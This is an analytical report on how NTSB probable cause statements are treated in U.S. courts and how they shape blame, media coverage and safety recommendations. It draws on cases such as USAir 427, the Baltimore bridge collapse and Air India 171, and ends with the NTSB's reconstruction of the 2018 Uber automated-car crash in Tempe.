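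Congress's 1934 compromise survives as section 1154(b) of title 49 of the U.S. Code, which says that no part of an NTSB report on an accident "may be admitted into evidence or used in a civil action for damages" over something the report mentions. Lawyers on both sides seem to accept the reason for this. Cynthia Lebow, who directed RAND's study of the NTSB, told Salon that the probable cause was too prejudicial for a jury. Terry O'Reilly, a lawyer for victims' families, agreed and quoted an old saying in his trade, "If you get the cop you get the verdict."

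### How courts apply the bar

Read literally, section 1154(b) bars the whole report from evidence, including facts that nobody disputes. Two federal appeals courts declined to read it that way, in *Berguido v. Eastern Air Lines* (1963) and *American Airlines v. United States* (1969). According to Rosa, they decided that excluding only the agency's views on the probable cause would best serve the law's purpose.

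The NTSB's regulations now make a similar distinction between two kinds of report. Under *§ 835.2 Definitions*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, a "Board accident report" contains the Board's determinations, including the probable cause, and no part of it may be admitted as evidence. A "factual accident report" contains the investigator's results, and the NTSB does not object if a court admits it.

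This was easy to apply while the NTSB published the facts and the cause separately. But around 2017 it began combining them in a single "final report" for many aviation accidents, as it already did for some marine and rail accidents. Courts have tended to exclude the whole combined report, including the facts.

In *Credle v. Smith & Smith* (2013), the families of six fishermen who died when their boat sank off New Jersey sued its owners. Their expert had relied on the NTSB's report, which included the probable cause. The judge barred him from mentioning any fact or conclusion based on it, and the case settled soon afterward. In *LeBlanc v. Panther Helicopters* (2018), the engine maker Rolls-Royce attached a final report to a motion about cell phone records. The court struck the report and the quotations from it, although the motion was only about what evidence another defendant had to hand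 over.

*Knous v. United States* (2013) arose from a light plane crash in Mississippi that killed the pilot and his wife. The NTSB had named the pilot's decision to keep flying into bad weather as the probable cause and an air traffic controller's failure to pass on precipitation information as a contributing factor. The plaintiffs' complaint cited the NTSB as finding that the controllers' failure was "a cause of the accident", ignoring the distinction between a probable cause and a contributing factor. When the government objected, the plaintiffs offered to reword their allegations without naming the agency. The judge rejected the offer because "passive voice may obscure who made the determination" but would not change where it came from.

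A later ruling shows how hard it can be to separate facts from opinions. In *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Technology* (2022), a federal court in Washington state struck an NTSB report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it. Schnader's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes the disputed passage, in which the NTSB wrote that signs of a helicopter part coming unstuck had appeared early enough for the required inspections to have caught them. One side called this a factual finding, but the court thought it went further. The court seems right, since the passage comes close to a finding that somebody's inspection failed.

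### Where the bar fails

Section 1154(b) works only if a lawyer invokes it. Rosa found four recent cases, two in federal courts and two in state courts, in which nobody did. In one, *Wetherilt v. Moore*, the pilot and the owner of a homebuilt plane in Arizona sued the mechanic who had inspected it the day before it crashed. The NTSB had concluded that the crash was caused by a loose nut in the elevator controls, resulting from incorrect installation or maintenance. The defense's expert told the jury that he agreed with that finding. The NTSB had not visited the site, and its report seems to have relied on an FAA inspector's work.

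A Mississippi pipeline case, *Elmore v. Dixie Pipeline*, went further. The trial court excluded an expert because his conclusions differed from the NTSB's probable cause, and the appeals court quoted the full statement with approval. The statement thus determined what evidence a jury could hear, which is close to what critics fear. But four cases in which the lawyers overlooked a statute are weak evidence about the thousands of others, in which lawyers presumably did not overlook it.

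The bar also applies only to civil suits for damages. After a ValuJet airliner crashed in the Florida Everglades in 1996, the NTSB found that the airline, the FAA and a maintenance company, SabreTech, each bore some responsibility. The criminal prosecution that followed relied partly on information from the NTSB's investigation, according to the House Subcommittee on Aviation's *The Trend Toward Criminalizing Aviation Accidents* (2000).

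Lawyers can draw on much of the agency's authority even when they use only the admissible facts. After a train derailed at Paulsboro, New Jersey, in 2012 and released toxic chemicals, one plaintiff's lawyer used the NTSB's factual reports in place of an expert. He told the jury that the NTSB had investigated and that "using logical connections, there's only one cause to this accident". The jury found for his client and awarded $500.

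### RAND's study of the NTSB

Critics of the probable cause statement mostly worry about its effects outside the courtroom. A lawyer can read it before choosing whom to sue, and an insurer can read it before deciding how much to offer, even if no jury ever sees it.

The best-known source for this concern is the RAND study that NTSB chairman Jim Hall commissioned. In *Remarks of Jim Hall, Chairman*, Hall explained that several very complex investigations had strained the party system, beginning with the investigation of the 1994 crash of USAir Flight 427. Another was the investigation of TWA Flight 800, which exploded off Long Island in 1996. Salon reported that Boeing, a party to that investigation, had failed to hand over its own study of fuel vapors in the 747's center tank. Boeing blamed a miscommunication between its civilian and military divisions.

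For its study of the NTSB, published in full as *Safety in the Skies* (2000), RAND gathered the views of people with a stake in accident investigations. It reported that they called the probable cause statement the "roadmap to liability".

The phrase is good evidence of what people in the industry believed. Those beliefs matter because a company that thinks the statement will cost it money will fight over the wording. But the phrase does not show how much the statement changed a verdict or a settlement, and some of those people had an interest in making the NTSB's work look decisive.

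RAND's finding that the NTSB demanded more proof in high-profile accidents is plausible, because the parties to a major airline crash have the money to challenge every step of the reasoning. In small-plane accidents, the complaint is that the NTSB demands too little. In 2017 the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) asked for an internal review of what it called "speculative probable cause reports", according to AviationPros' *AOPA Calls for NTSB Internal Review Over Suspected Speculation* (2017). One of AOPA's examples, AIN (2017) reported, was a 2015 crash that the NTSB attributed partly to the pilot's "acute cardiac event", although the autopsy had not shown one.

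A finding like that could matter in a lawsuit, because a faulty part looks less important if the pilot had collapsed at the controls. The pilot's family would also find it hard to dispute. AOPA's *The Impact of NTSB Reports in Civil Litigation* points out that pilots and their families, unlike manufacturers, are rarely parties to an investigation.

*Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000) recommended "a more expansive statement of causation" in its summary. Such a statement might make any one company look less like the sole culprit, but it could also give plaintiffs more companies to sue, because it would contain more detail about the causes. The statement on the Washington collision, for example, points a lawyer to the FAA, the Army and the airlines.

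Hall's public response was about staffing rather than RAND's advice. FlightGlobal reported that he accused the White House budget office of risking lives by ignoring his requests for more investigators. There is little sign that the NTSB adopted RAND's advice as a general rule. The Washington statement is expansive, but it came about 25 years later.

### How much proof a probable cause needs

USAir Flight 427, a Boeing 737, rolled over and dived into the ground near Pittsburgh in September 1994, killing all 132 people on board. The rudder had swung hard to one side. Because the flight recorder did not track the pedals, its data could not establish whether a pilot had pushed the rudder there or the mechanism had jammed and moved it the wrong way. The NTSB's investigation took more than four years, and PBS ranks it with the TWA Flight 800 investigation as one of the two longest in the agency's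 history.

Boeing argued that the NTSB needed "conclusive" evidence to name a probable cause. That is a strange standard for a finding of probability, and it would have left the crash unexplained. It would also have suited the company that built the rudder system, since a manufacturer benefits from a high standard when the evidence points to its product and from a low one when it points to the crew.

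The NTSB rejected Boeing's standard. In March 1999, it determined that the probable cause was a loss of control after the rudder moved to its limit, and added that the rudder had "most likely" moved opposite to the pilots' command because a valve had jammed. The statement therefore has two degrees of certainty, much as ICAO's manual recommends, and a lawyer for either side could use part of it.

By then Boeing had found through its own tests that the rudder system could jam. Salon reported that the company brought this finding to the NTSB and that the redesign cost well over $100 million. Hall took this as proof that the party system worked. O'Reilly credited Boeing with "a rare burst of honesty" but thought the public should not have to rely on the company being honest.

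The standard of proof also affected the findings on an earlier crash. In 1991 United Airlines Flight 585, another 737, crashed at Colorado Springs, killing 25 people, and the NTSB could not decide whether wind or the rudder had caused it. In 2001, after the USAir investigation, it revised its report and attributed that crash to the rudder too, so the families waited ten years for an official cause.

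### Petitions to change the cause

The NTSB can also change its mind after a petition for reconsideration, although the petitioner can't simply repeat arguments from the original investigation.

On November 30, 2018, a Cessna Citation, N525EG, crashed shortly after takeoff from Jeffersonville, Indiana. Its winglets, from the company Tamarack, had a system that moved small surfaces near the wingtips to reduce the load on the wings. Aviation Lessons Unlearned's *Aviation Accidents and Lessons Unlearned LXXVII* quotes the original probable cause, from November 2021, as the "asymmetric deployment" of that system on the left wing "for undetermined reason". Tamarack petitioned the NTSB, which withdrew the finding against the system.

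The Tamarack case shows that a manufacturer can win a petition, and that the original finding can be wrong or at least poorly supported. While that finding stood, anyone suing or insuring Tamarack could read it. A company that settled a claim because of such a finding before it was revised would probably not get its money back.

Petitioners cannot appeal the NTSB's denial in court. In *Joshi v. NTSB* (2015), a father challenged a report that blamed his daughter, the pilot, for a 2006 crash in Indiana that killed her and her four passengers. He had hired engineers to reconstruct the flight and argued that a second aircraft had contributed to the crash. The NTSB denied his petitions, and the appeals court held that it had no power to review the NTSB's reports or its denial, because neither had legal consequences.

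That is true in the narrow sense that a probable cause doesn't oblige anyone to pay. But if the statement also affects settlements, the people it hurts can appeal only to the NTSB. RAND seems to have seen some of this problem. According to Kahl (2001), in *The Book Shelf*, a review for an air crash victims' group, RAND suggested that claimants and their lawyers should be able to petition when a lawsuit turns up new evidence.

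### Lawsuits that did not wait for a cause

In some important cases, the parties settled before the NTSB issued its report. This suggests that the probable cause statement is not the main thing driving lawsuits, since the parties would presumably have waited for it if it were. The cargo ship *El Faro* sank in a hurricane in October 2015, killing all 33 of its crew. The owners had settled all of the families' wrongful death suits by April 2017, and the NTSB's report came out that December. In a smaller case, *Wilson v. Sorenson*, the parties settled seven months after the accident and 20 months before the NTSB finished its report.

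Both 737 MAX crashes also led to lawsuits, although the official reports used different formats. Boeing accepted liability for the Ethiopian Airlines crash in a Chicago court in November 2021, about 13 months before Ethiopia's investigators published their probable cause. Families had also sued Boeing over the Lion Air crash, for which Indonesia listed nine contributing factors. Both crashes killed everyone on board and involved a wealthy manufacturer, which was probably enough reason for plaintiffs' lawyers to sue regardless of the report's format.

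In the litigation over the Washington collision, the US government admitted liability in December 2025, a month before the Board voted. American Airlines and its subsidiary PSA asked the court to dismiss the claims against them. A lawyer quoted by Wisner Baum, a firm that represents plaintiffs, expected the NTSB's findings to "provide a roadmap for both parties", though lawyers would still have to build their own cases. This claim is weaker than the one RAND heard, because it covers witnesses and evidence as well as the cause.

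Many courts put cases on hold until the NTSB finishes, which might suggest they are waiting for the probable cause. In *LeBlanc*, the parties could not begin exchanging evidence until the NTSB reported, more than two years after the accident. After smoke filled a Washington Metro tunnel in 2015, killing one passenger and injuring 91, a court paused about 100 suits until the final report.

But the waiting usually has more to do with the evidence, because the NTSB holds the wreckage and restricts what the parties to an investigation can release. In *Hall v. High Mountain Aviation*, the NTSB finished its report on a 2013 crash in June 2015. More than two years later, the lawyers on both sides had the probable cause but still lacked the laboratory data on whatever had blocked the fuel, and their experts could not work without it.

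The statement also doesn't always predict who wins. In *Knous*, the NTSB had listed the controller's failure as a contributing factor, but after a trial the judge found that the controller had acted reasonably and that the government was not at fault. In *Joshi*, the NTSB blamed the pilot, yet the lawsuit against the FAA had ended in a settlement. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but both outcomes would be odd if the statement decided who was liable.

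A company may gain more from access to the investigation than from a favorable probable cause. The Daily Journal reported in February 2025 that representatives of the airline, the Army, the FAA and the manufacturers were taking part in the Washington investigation, while the families' lawyers could not. Doug Herlihy, a former NTSB investigator, told Salon that party members "are preparing for litigation while they serve as party members". Lebow opposed admitting the families' lawyers because she feared a rush to sign up clients. Dropping the probable cause would not change which companies take part.

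### What happens under other formats

American courts also exclude official reports that have no probable cause statement from the Board. In *Snider v. Sterling Airways*, about a crash that killed two Forest Service employees and their pilot, the judge told the jury to disregard both the NTSB's accident report and the Forest Service's, although no statute protected the Forest Service's. The U.S. Code section *Reports not evidence in civil actions for damages* similarly bars railroads' accident reports from evidence.

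The litigation over the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill shows that a big case may have little need for such reports. At least six bodies investigated the 2010 explosion. The judge excluded the joint report by the Coast Guard and the Interior Department under a separate statute. The judge also excluded a presidential commission's report because sorting out the hearsay in it would have taken too long. The lawyers went ahead with more than 500 days of depositions and over 100 expert reports of their own.

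In other countries, whether a report can be used in court doesn't depend on whether it names a single cause. Australia's investigator, the ATSB, names no cause, but Australian law bars its final reports from civil and criminal trials, though not from coroners' inquests. English investigators don't have to name a single probable cause, and the Court of Appeal decided in *Hoyle v Rogers* (2014) that a judge could admit an official report on a vintage biplane crash as evidence in a suit against the pilot. A list of factors may therefore put an English defendant at greater legal risk than a probable cause statement puts an American one.

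No study seems to have isolated the effect of the format on lawsuits. Such a study would be hard to do because it would need settlements from similar crashes under different formats, and settlements are often confidential. Comparing countries would also mean separating the effect of the wording from differences in damages, juries and rules of evidence. It would be more practical to compare settlement offers in American cases before and after the NTSB published the probable cause, since the law would stay the same. But the NTSB often publishes the probable cause along with the facts, and either could change the offers.

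## Does the format change who is blamed and what is fixed?

The format's effect on readers is easier to study than its effect on lawsuits, because researchers can give people different reports on the same accident and compare what those readers want to fix. Heraghty, Dekker and Rae did this in *Accident Report Interpretation* (2018) with 93 people from three construction companies, including engineers, construction managers and safety advisers.

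The accident was real, and nobody was hurt. Two fitters were tightening bolts at the top of an industrial vessel in London when one of them knocked off a torque multiplier, a tool that increases a wrench's turning force. It fell eight floors. The fitters' risk assessment called for a lanyard on the tool and mats to catch anything they dropped, but they used neither. They needed the multiplier only because the larger wrench that one of them preferred was unavailable for commercial reasons.

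The researchers randomly gave each participant one of three reports and asked for three corrective actions. The traditional report was the original from the construction project, with identifying details removed. It was a single story that concentrated on the workers' mistakes. Heraghty wrote the other two. His systems report gave a short summary and then the strengths and weaknesses of the briefing, the staffing, the tools, the workplace and the task. His multiple-stories report reproduced each person's account word for word, even where they conflicted, and listed as contributing factors the constraints those people described.

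| Report | Proposals focused on people | Share of proposals | Proposals to punish someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 27 | 28% | 4 |
| Systems | 8 | 8% | 0 |
| Multiple stories | 5 | 5% | 0 |

This difference is large and unlikely to be due to chance. One reader of the traditional report recommended "immediate dismissal of mechanical crew". But 15 of that report's 27 proposals were just remarks about what people should have done, such as using the lanyards. Without such remarks, the counts fall to 12, 2 and 1, which is still a clear gap. There were also only four demands for punishment, and the same person may have made more than one of them.

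More than 70 percent of the proposals from readers of the traditional report still concerned tools, procedures or the workplace. People who know an industry can apparently propose such changes even when a report concentrates on the workers.

The main problem with the experiment is that the reports differed in facts as well as style. Heraghty's two alternative versions included background that the traditional one left out, and that alone might have changed people's minds. Heraghty and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a report's style determines which facts get into it. That is plausible for a safety manager writing up a dropped tool, but less so for the NTSB, whose staff write dozens of findings whatever the probable cause turns out to be.

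Heraghty also worked for one of the companies, and the results use his sorting of the proposals, although a second person sorted them independently and mostly agreed. The participants had nothing at stake. A manager reviewing an accident on his own site might be keener to blame a fitter, or more reluctant if the two have to work together the next day.

None of the three reports ended with a probable cause statement, so the experiment shows that a report's overall content and style can affect readers, but not that the format of its conclusions does. In a more direct test, all readers would get the same facts and findings, followed by either a probable cause with contributing factors ranked below it or an unranked list of the same items. Researchers would then ask both groups who was at fault and what to fix.

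### The loose wire and the bridge

Most people will never read an accident report, so the headlines probably matter more than the report's format. On March 26, 2024, the containership *Dali* lost power while leaving Baltimore and hit a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge. Much of the bridge collapsed, and six highway workers died.

The NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* traces the probable cause to a signal wire that was loose in its terminal because someone had installed the wire's label badly. The loose connection caused a blackout, and the ship lost propulsion and steering close to the bridge.

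The Board then listed several contributing factors. The crew had little time to recover. The bridge lacked protection against ship collisions, which the Maryland Transportation Authority could have added if it had carried out a vulnerability assessment that a national association of highway officials recommended. Nobody had an effective way to immediately tell the workers to get off the bridge.

Deutsche Welle's headline was *US: Baltimore bridge collapse caused by one faulty wire* (Camino Gonzalez, 2025), and the Washington Examiner's was *NTSB identifies loose wire as probable cause of ‘preventable’ Baltimore bridge collapse* (2025). Both are slightly wrong, because the Board gave the wire as the probable cause of the *contact* between the ship and the bridge. For the collapse and the deaths, it also pointed to the missing protection, which neither headline mentions.

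The NTSB made this mistake easy with its press release, *Loose Wire on Containership Dali Leads to Blackouts* (2025). The headline is accurate, but the first sentence traces events from the wire to the blackout, the collision, the collapse and the deaths without mentioning the bridge's defenses.

This partly supports IFALPA's claim that journalists read only the paragraph on causes, though the headline writers here used only part of it. An unranked list might not have helped much, because a loose wire that brings down a bridge is a remarkable story and most editors would pick it out of a list of ten factors.

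The Board might have changed the headlines more by choosing a different event to explain. If it had stated the probable cause of the *collapse*, it would have found it much harder to give the bridge's lack of protection a lower rank, because protection that kept the ship from reaching the bridge would have prevented the collapse even after the ship lost power. Neither the NTSB's format nor ICAO's specifies which event to explain when one accident leads to another.

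The Maryland Transportation Authority, which owns the bridge, rejected any share of the blame. According to CBS News, it called the collapse "the sole fault of the DALI" and said the bridge had complied with its federal permits. The authority may have felt safer saying so because the Board had listed the ship first. But Australia's aviation regulator objected just as firmly after the Lockhart River crash, when the ATSB used an unranked list of factors.

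### Air India Flight 171

Press coverage of Air India Flight 171 suggests that leaving the probable cause statement out of a report does not greatly reduce how much the press blames pilots, so these statements are probably not the main reason for that blame.

On June 12, 2025, a Boeing 787 bound for London crashed shortly after takeoff from Ahmedabad, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) issued a 15-page preliminary report a month later. According to Fortune's *Fuel to Air India jet engines was cut off moments before crash* (2025), the report drew no conclusions and assigned no blame. It did state that both fuel control switches had moved from "run" to "cutoff" within a second of each other. It also paraphrased an exchange in which one pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other replied that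 he had not.

That was enough for many journalists to blame the pilots. Newslaundry's *Did global media rush to blame pilots in Air India crash?* (2025), a review of coverage in several countries, found that the BBC titled a video "Pilot cut off fuel to engines - no fault with plane" and later changed the title. Many of the foreign stories it examined left out a fact in the preliminary report that suggested another possible cause. In 2018 the FAA had warned that the locking feature on such switches might be disengaged, and Air India had not carried out the inspections because they were optional.

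The coverage was mixed. Le Monde's headline was about renewed doubts over Boeing, and most Indian television programs defended the pilots. But a *Deccan Herald* editorial, which Newslaundry also describes, said the report pointed to the most probable cause without explaining the reasons behind it. The newspaper in effect supplied a probable cause, since the AAIB had not named one.

Alt News points out that the paraphrased exchange identified neither speaker and never mentioned fuel or switches. Some engineers think the pilots may have been talking about the autothrottle. This is possible, but the AAIB placed the exchange right after its account of the switches, and almost everyone took it to be about fuel. That includes Justice Bagchi of India's Supreme Court, though ThePrint quotes him as seeing no suggestion of fault in the report.

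The investigators objected to the coverage. The AAIB explained that a preliminary report establishes what happened, not why (National Herald, *AAIB urges restraint amid speculation on factors influencing AI171 crash*). Homendy called the stories "premature and speculative" (Godbole, 2025, *Air India crash*). An Indian pilots' federation sent legal notices to the *Wall Street Journal* and Reuters.

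This case is not a clean test of the list format, because a preliminary report has no list of contributing factors and the NTSB does not give a probable cause at that stage either. Some of the damage also came from leaks, since the *Journal* had reported a focus on the pilots' actions two days before the AAIB published anything. The case does show that people can assign blame from a few facts and a line of dialogue, which supports the argument for an official explanation more than it supports either format.

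The choice of facts in a report may matter more than the heading above them. Alt News contrasts the Indian report with the preliminary report on the Jeju Air crash in South Korea, which killed 179 people in December 2024. The South Korean investigators described the flight, the wreckage and the evidence of a bird strike, but said little about the crew beyond their experience. This may have been partly because the recordings of the flight's last four minutes were missing.

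In November 2026, 17 months after the Air India crash, the final report was still unpublished and the cause officially unknown. In July a minister had told parliament that investigators had so far found no defect in the locking mechanism of the fuel switches (Xinhua, *Indian gov't says no defects found in fuel switch*, 2026). This weakens one alternative explanation but does not establish who or what moved the switches. On November 18 the government's lawyer told the Supreme Court that the investigation was nearly over and asked for two to three more weeks (Mohanty, *'Ahmedabad Air India crash probe in final stages': Centre tells SC*, 2026). The captain's father is among those asking for an independent inquiry, and Mehta's *Air India AI 171 Crash* reports that the court has put that request on hold until the bureau finishes.

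### How often the NTSB names organizations

The format could also affect what investigators write. Critics often complain that investigators blame most accidents on human error and stop looking once they have found somebody to blame. Holloway and Johnson, in *On the Prevalence of Organizational Factors in Recent U.S. Transportation Accidents*, tested both complaints on 114 full NTSB reports from 1996 to 2004.

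Michael Holloway, a NASA engineer, and Chris Johnson, a computer scientist at the University of Glasgow, independently split every probable cause statement into its causes and contributing factors and sorted them into categories. They did not reconcile their answers, so the table gives a range where they differed. "Organizations" covers companies and regulators. The remaining causes mostly concerned equipment and its design.

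| Type of accident | Reports | Causes and factors involving individuals | Causes and factors involving organizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 30 | 42–43% | 44–47% |
| Rail | 28 | 30–36% | 48–54% |
| Highway | 21 | 31–36% | 42–44% |
| Marine | 16 | 24–29% | 51–54% |
| Pipeline | 11 | 9–21% | 68–71% |
| Hazardous materials | 8 | 14% | 67–71% |
| All | 114 | 31–32% | 49–50% |

Only 15 or 16 of the 114 reports named an individual's error without naming an organization as well, while 33 to 40 named an organization but no individual's error. Holloway and Johnson counted all maintenance errors as individual failures, so if anything they understated the role of organizations. They concluded that both complaints are false for major NTSB investigations.

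This is good evidence against the claim that a board required to name a probable cause will overlook organizations. The evidence is weaker for aviation, where nine of the 30 reports named individuals and no organization. Those nine were more than half of all the reports in the study that did so.

The totals also combine probable causes with contributing factors, and the critics' complaint is partly about how causes are ranked. Holloway and Johnson give separate figures only for highway accidents. Adding up their categories shows that individuals accounted for about half of the probable causes but only about a fifth of the contributing factors. Organizations accounted for 34 to 39 percent of the probable causes and about half of the contributing factors. In highway accidents, at least, the NTSB identified organizations' roles but tended to list them as contributing factors, much as The Air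 Current described. Someone who read only the probable cause would therefore have seen a larger share of the blame placed on individuals than someone who also read the contributing factors.

Holloway and Johnson's earlier study of Canadian aviation reports from 1996 to 2002 also found that investigators cited organizational and other systemic factors more often than simple human error. Canadian investigators use a different format, so the similar results are slight evidence that the format does not determine which factors investigators cite.

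Holloway and Johnson's conclusion seems to conflict with the analysis of US commercial aviation accidents by Shappell and colleagues (2007), in which organizational factors were rare. This is probably partly because Holloway and Johnson left out the NTSB's short reports, which usually follow smaller investigations. They acknowledge that their results therefore don't apply to the great majority of accidents.

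### The "bad apple index"

A less formal count covers only the upper rank. Andy Evans of Aerossurance, an aviation safety consultancy, began it after an online argument about the NTSB's statement on an airliner crash in Guam two decades earlier. The statement blamed only the crew, and some people objected that investigators had become more sophisticated since then. Aerossurance's *NTSB Probable Causes and Bad Apples (and the Bad Apple Index)* gives the results for full aviation reports from 2016 onward.

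He gave a report one point if the probable cause faulted the pilots, and half a point if it named both a pilot's decision and the company's culture. The first eight reports scored 5.5 out of 8, or 69 percent. By May 2021 the score was 8.5 out of 17, or 50 percent.

The apparent improvement depends partly on one odd score. In one case, the NTSB found that an elevator had jammed and praised the captain for rejecting the takeoff in time. Evans scored this as minus one, so good flying in one accident canceled out a pilot's blame in another. Scoring it as zero would bring the total to 9.5 out of 17, or 56 percent. The nine later reports would then score four points, or 44 percent. That is still lower than the first eight, but the numbers are too small to show a trend.

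The index has other weaknesses. One person did the scoring, and his company may benefit from the idea that official reports need expert interpretation. He quotes most of the statements only in part, though his entry for the 2021 report on the Ketchikan collision agrees with the wording Homendy quoted about the limitations of see-and-avoid. One 2020 statement began with a first officer's inappropriate response but also criticized the industry's selection of pilots and the FAA's delay in setting up a database of pilot records. It received a full point, the same score as a statement that blamed only the pilot.

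But the index is compatible with Holloway and Johnson's results, because an agency can discuss organizations in most of its reports and still begin half of its aviation statements with the crew. Evans himself thinks the contributing factors are often a better guide to what caused an accident than the probable cause.

In one of his eight original cases, the order changed before the vote. After a medical helicopter crashed at Frisco, Colorado, the draft statement put the pilot first. Board member Robert Sumwalt objected that this "points to the last person who made the last mistake" and asked his colleagues to look further. The final version gave the probable cause as a preflight check that had drained the hydraulic pressure, together with the lack of a noticeable warning, and moved the pilot's actions to the lower rank.

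Sumwalt's objection is close to the ATSB's case against the relative-to-occurrence test, but he made it within the American format and largely got his way. This is a point in favor of the public vote, since a member had to argue about the order openly. It also means that the pilot's place in the statement depended on which members took part that day. In Evans's second case after this one, a balloon crash, the Board still put the pilot's "pattern of poor decision-making" first.

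### Whether recommendations follow the cause

Ranking the pilot first would matter less if the recommendations dealt with everything else. The Baltimore investigation suggests that they can. The NTSB made 22 new recommendations, which break down by subject as follows.

| Subject | Recommendations | Place in the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Wire labels and loose connections | 4 | Probable cause |
| Protecting bridges from ships | 4 | Contributing factor |
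| Warning people on or near a bridge | 5 | Contributing factor |
| Other ship equipment, procedures and safety management | 7 | Not named |
| Voyage data recorders | 2 | Not named |

Sorting the recommendations is a matter of judgment, since one of the four about wires also covers emergency generators, but fewer than a fifth addressed the wire that got the headlines. The NTSB marked only the four about protecting bridges as urgent. In those, it told 30 owners across the country to work out how likely their bridges were to collapse after a ship strike and to reduce the risk where it was too high.

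This makes sense, because a loose wire is only one of many ways for a ship to lose power, and better protection would help against all of them. Similarly, in the Alaska Airlines case, the FAA received more recommendations than Boeing, although the statement ranked it lower. The ranking and the recommendations did match in the Washington collision, where the FAA came first in the statement and received 33 of the 50 recommendations. Three well-known cases can't establish how the NTSB usually works, but they suggest that its staff base recommendations on the findings and not simply on the probable cause.

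Counting recommendations is also a poor way to compare countries. The ATSB prefers to persuade an organization to fix a safety issue during the investigation, and if that works, it may issue no formal recommendation. When it does issue one, it describes the problem and lets the recipient choose the remedy. An Australian report with no recommendations might therefore have led to more fixes than an American report with many.

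The format could affect whether anyone carries out the recommendations, which is what matters in the end. A regulator named in the probable cause may feel more pressure to act than one named only in a long list of findings. The NTSB tracks the status of its recommendations, so researchers could compare those tied to the probable cause with those tied only to a contributing factor or a finding. They would have to allow for cost, because replacing a label is much cheaper than protecting a bridge.

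### Accident type, era and money

The type of accident seems to have a large effect on who gets named. In Holloway and Johnson's study, the same agency used the same format in the same years, yet individuals made up more than 40 percent of the causes in aviation and at most 21 percent in pipeline accidents. Investigators of a plane crash can examine the pilot's last recorded actions, but a corroded pipe may have nobody near it when it fails, so they have to ask who was supposed to inspect it. Comparing an American list of plane crashes with another country's list of rail accidents would therefore measure this difference along with the effect of the format.

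Ideas about safety also change. The NTSB's format was essentially the same at the time of the 1997 Guam crash as in 2025 and 2026, when the Board named Boeing and the FAA first in its statements on the Alaska Airlines and Washington accidents. Its members had come to see human error differently, and that probably explains more of the change in blame than anything in the law.

Australia's change of format in 1983 is closer to an experiment. Its investigators stopped naming a cause but still applied a strict test for including a factor, and for years afterward organizations rarely appeared in their reports. This suggests that the word "cause" was not what had kept organizations out. The ATSB claims that its later link-by-link test finds more of the remote safety issues, but accepts that in many cases the difference may be "a matter of nuance" and that other methods would produce similar findings.

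The effects of money and evidence are harder to separate from the effect of the format. An investigator with a large team and two good flight recorders can spend months examining a company's management, while one with a light aircraft, no recorder and a long queue of other cases may never look beyond the pilot's actions.

The duty to name a cause might also do some harm here, because staff may be tempted to fill a gap in the evidence with a guess about the pilot. The dispute over the 2015 crash that the NTSB attributed partly to a cardiac event is an example. AIN reports that James Coon of the pilots' association AOPA wanted the agency to admit that it could not determine the cause of that accident and two others. Christopher Hart, then the NTSB's chairman, had already replied that the autopsy showed significant heart disease and that a heart attack minutes before a fatal crash may leave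 no trace. His reply shows that a heart attack was possible, but a probable cause requires more than that. The format did not force the agency to name a cause, however, since the NTSB had left the cause of the 1991 Colorado Springs crash undetermined for ten years. Hart also said that the agency was pushing for crash-resistant recorders. These would probably improve the accuracy of small-plane reports more than any change in their wording.

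## How official reports have explained crashes of automated vehicles

An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018. The car had recorded what its sensors detected, how its software classified those objects and where the safety driver was looking. The NTSB could reconstruct the last six seconds before impact in detail, but it still had to decide how to rank the software, the company and the safety driver as causes.

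### How the Tempe car hit a pedestrian it had detected

The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an automated driving system it was still developing. The system did all the driving on routes that Uber had mapped. An employee, called the operator, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

At 9:58 p.m., a car driven by an automated system was traveling at about 45 mph when a 49-year-old woman pushed a bicycle across the road ahead of it, where there was no crosswalk. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

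| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
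| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from what objects of that type usually do. But whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded those positions. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, most of which seemed to be standing still or traveling along the next lane. Uber also hadn't designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

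With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Avoiding it would have required braking harder than 0.71 g (71 percent of the acceleration of gravity), the most that Uber allowed the system to use. The car could have braked at about 0.92 g on that road. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay, which it called "action suppression", because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the system did not brake or warn the operator.

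When the one-second delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the system still could not avoid the crash within its braking limit. Uber had designed it not to brake hard only to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at a constant 0.71 g for the last 1.2 seconds would have cut the impact speed to under 20 mph, although real brakes take time to build up force.

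The Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the crash or made it less severe, but Uber switched it off whenever the automated system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash with its own system on, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and it had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, found that the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

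The operator was streaming a television show on her phone throughout the trip. She looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads, and did so 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked down about six seconds before the impact, looked up with one second left, and started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

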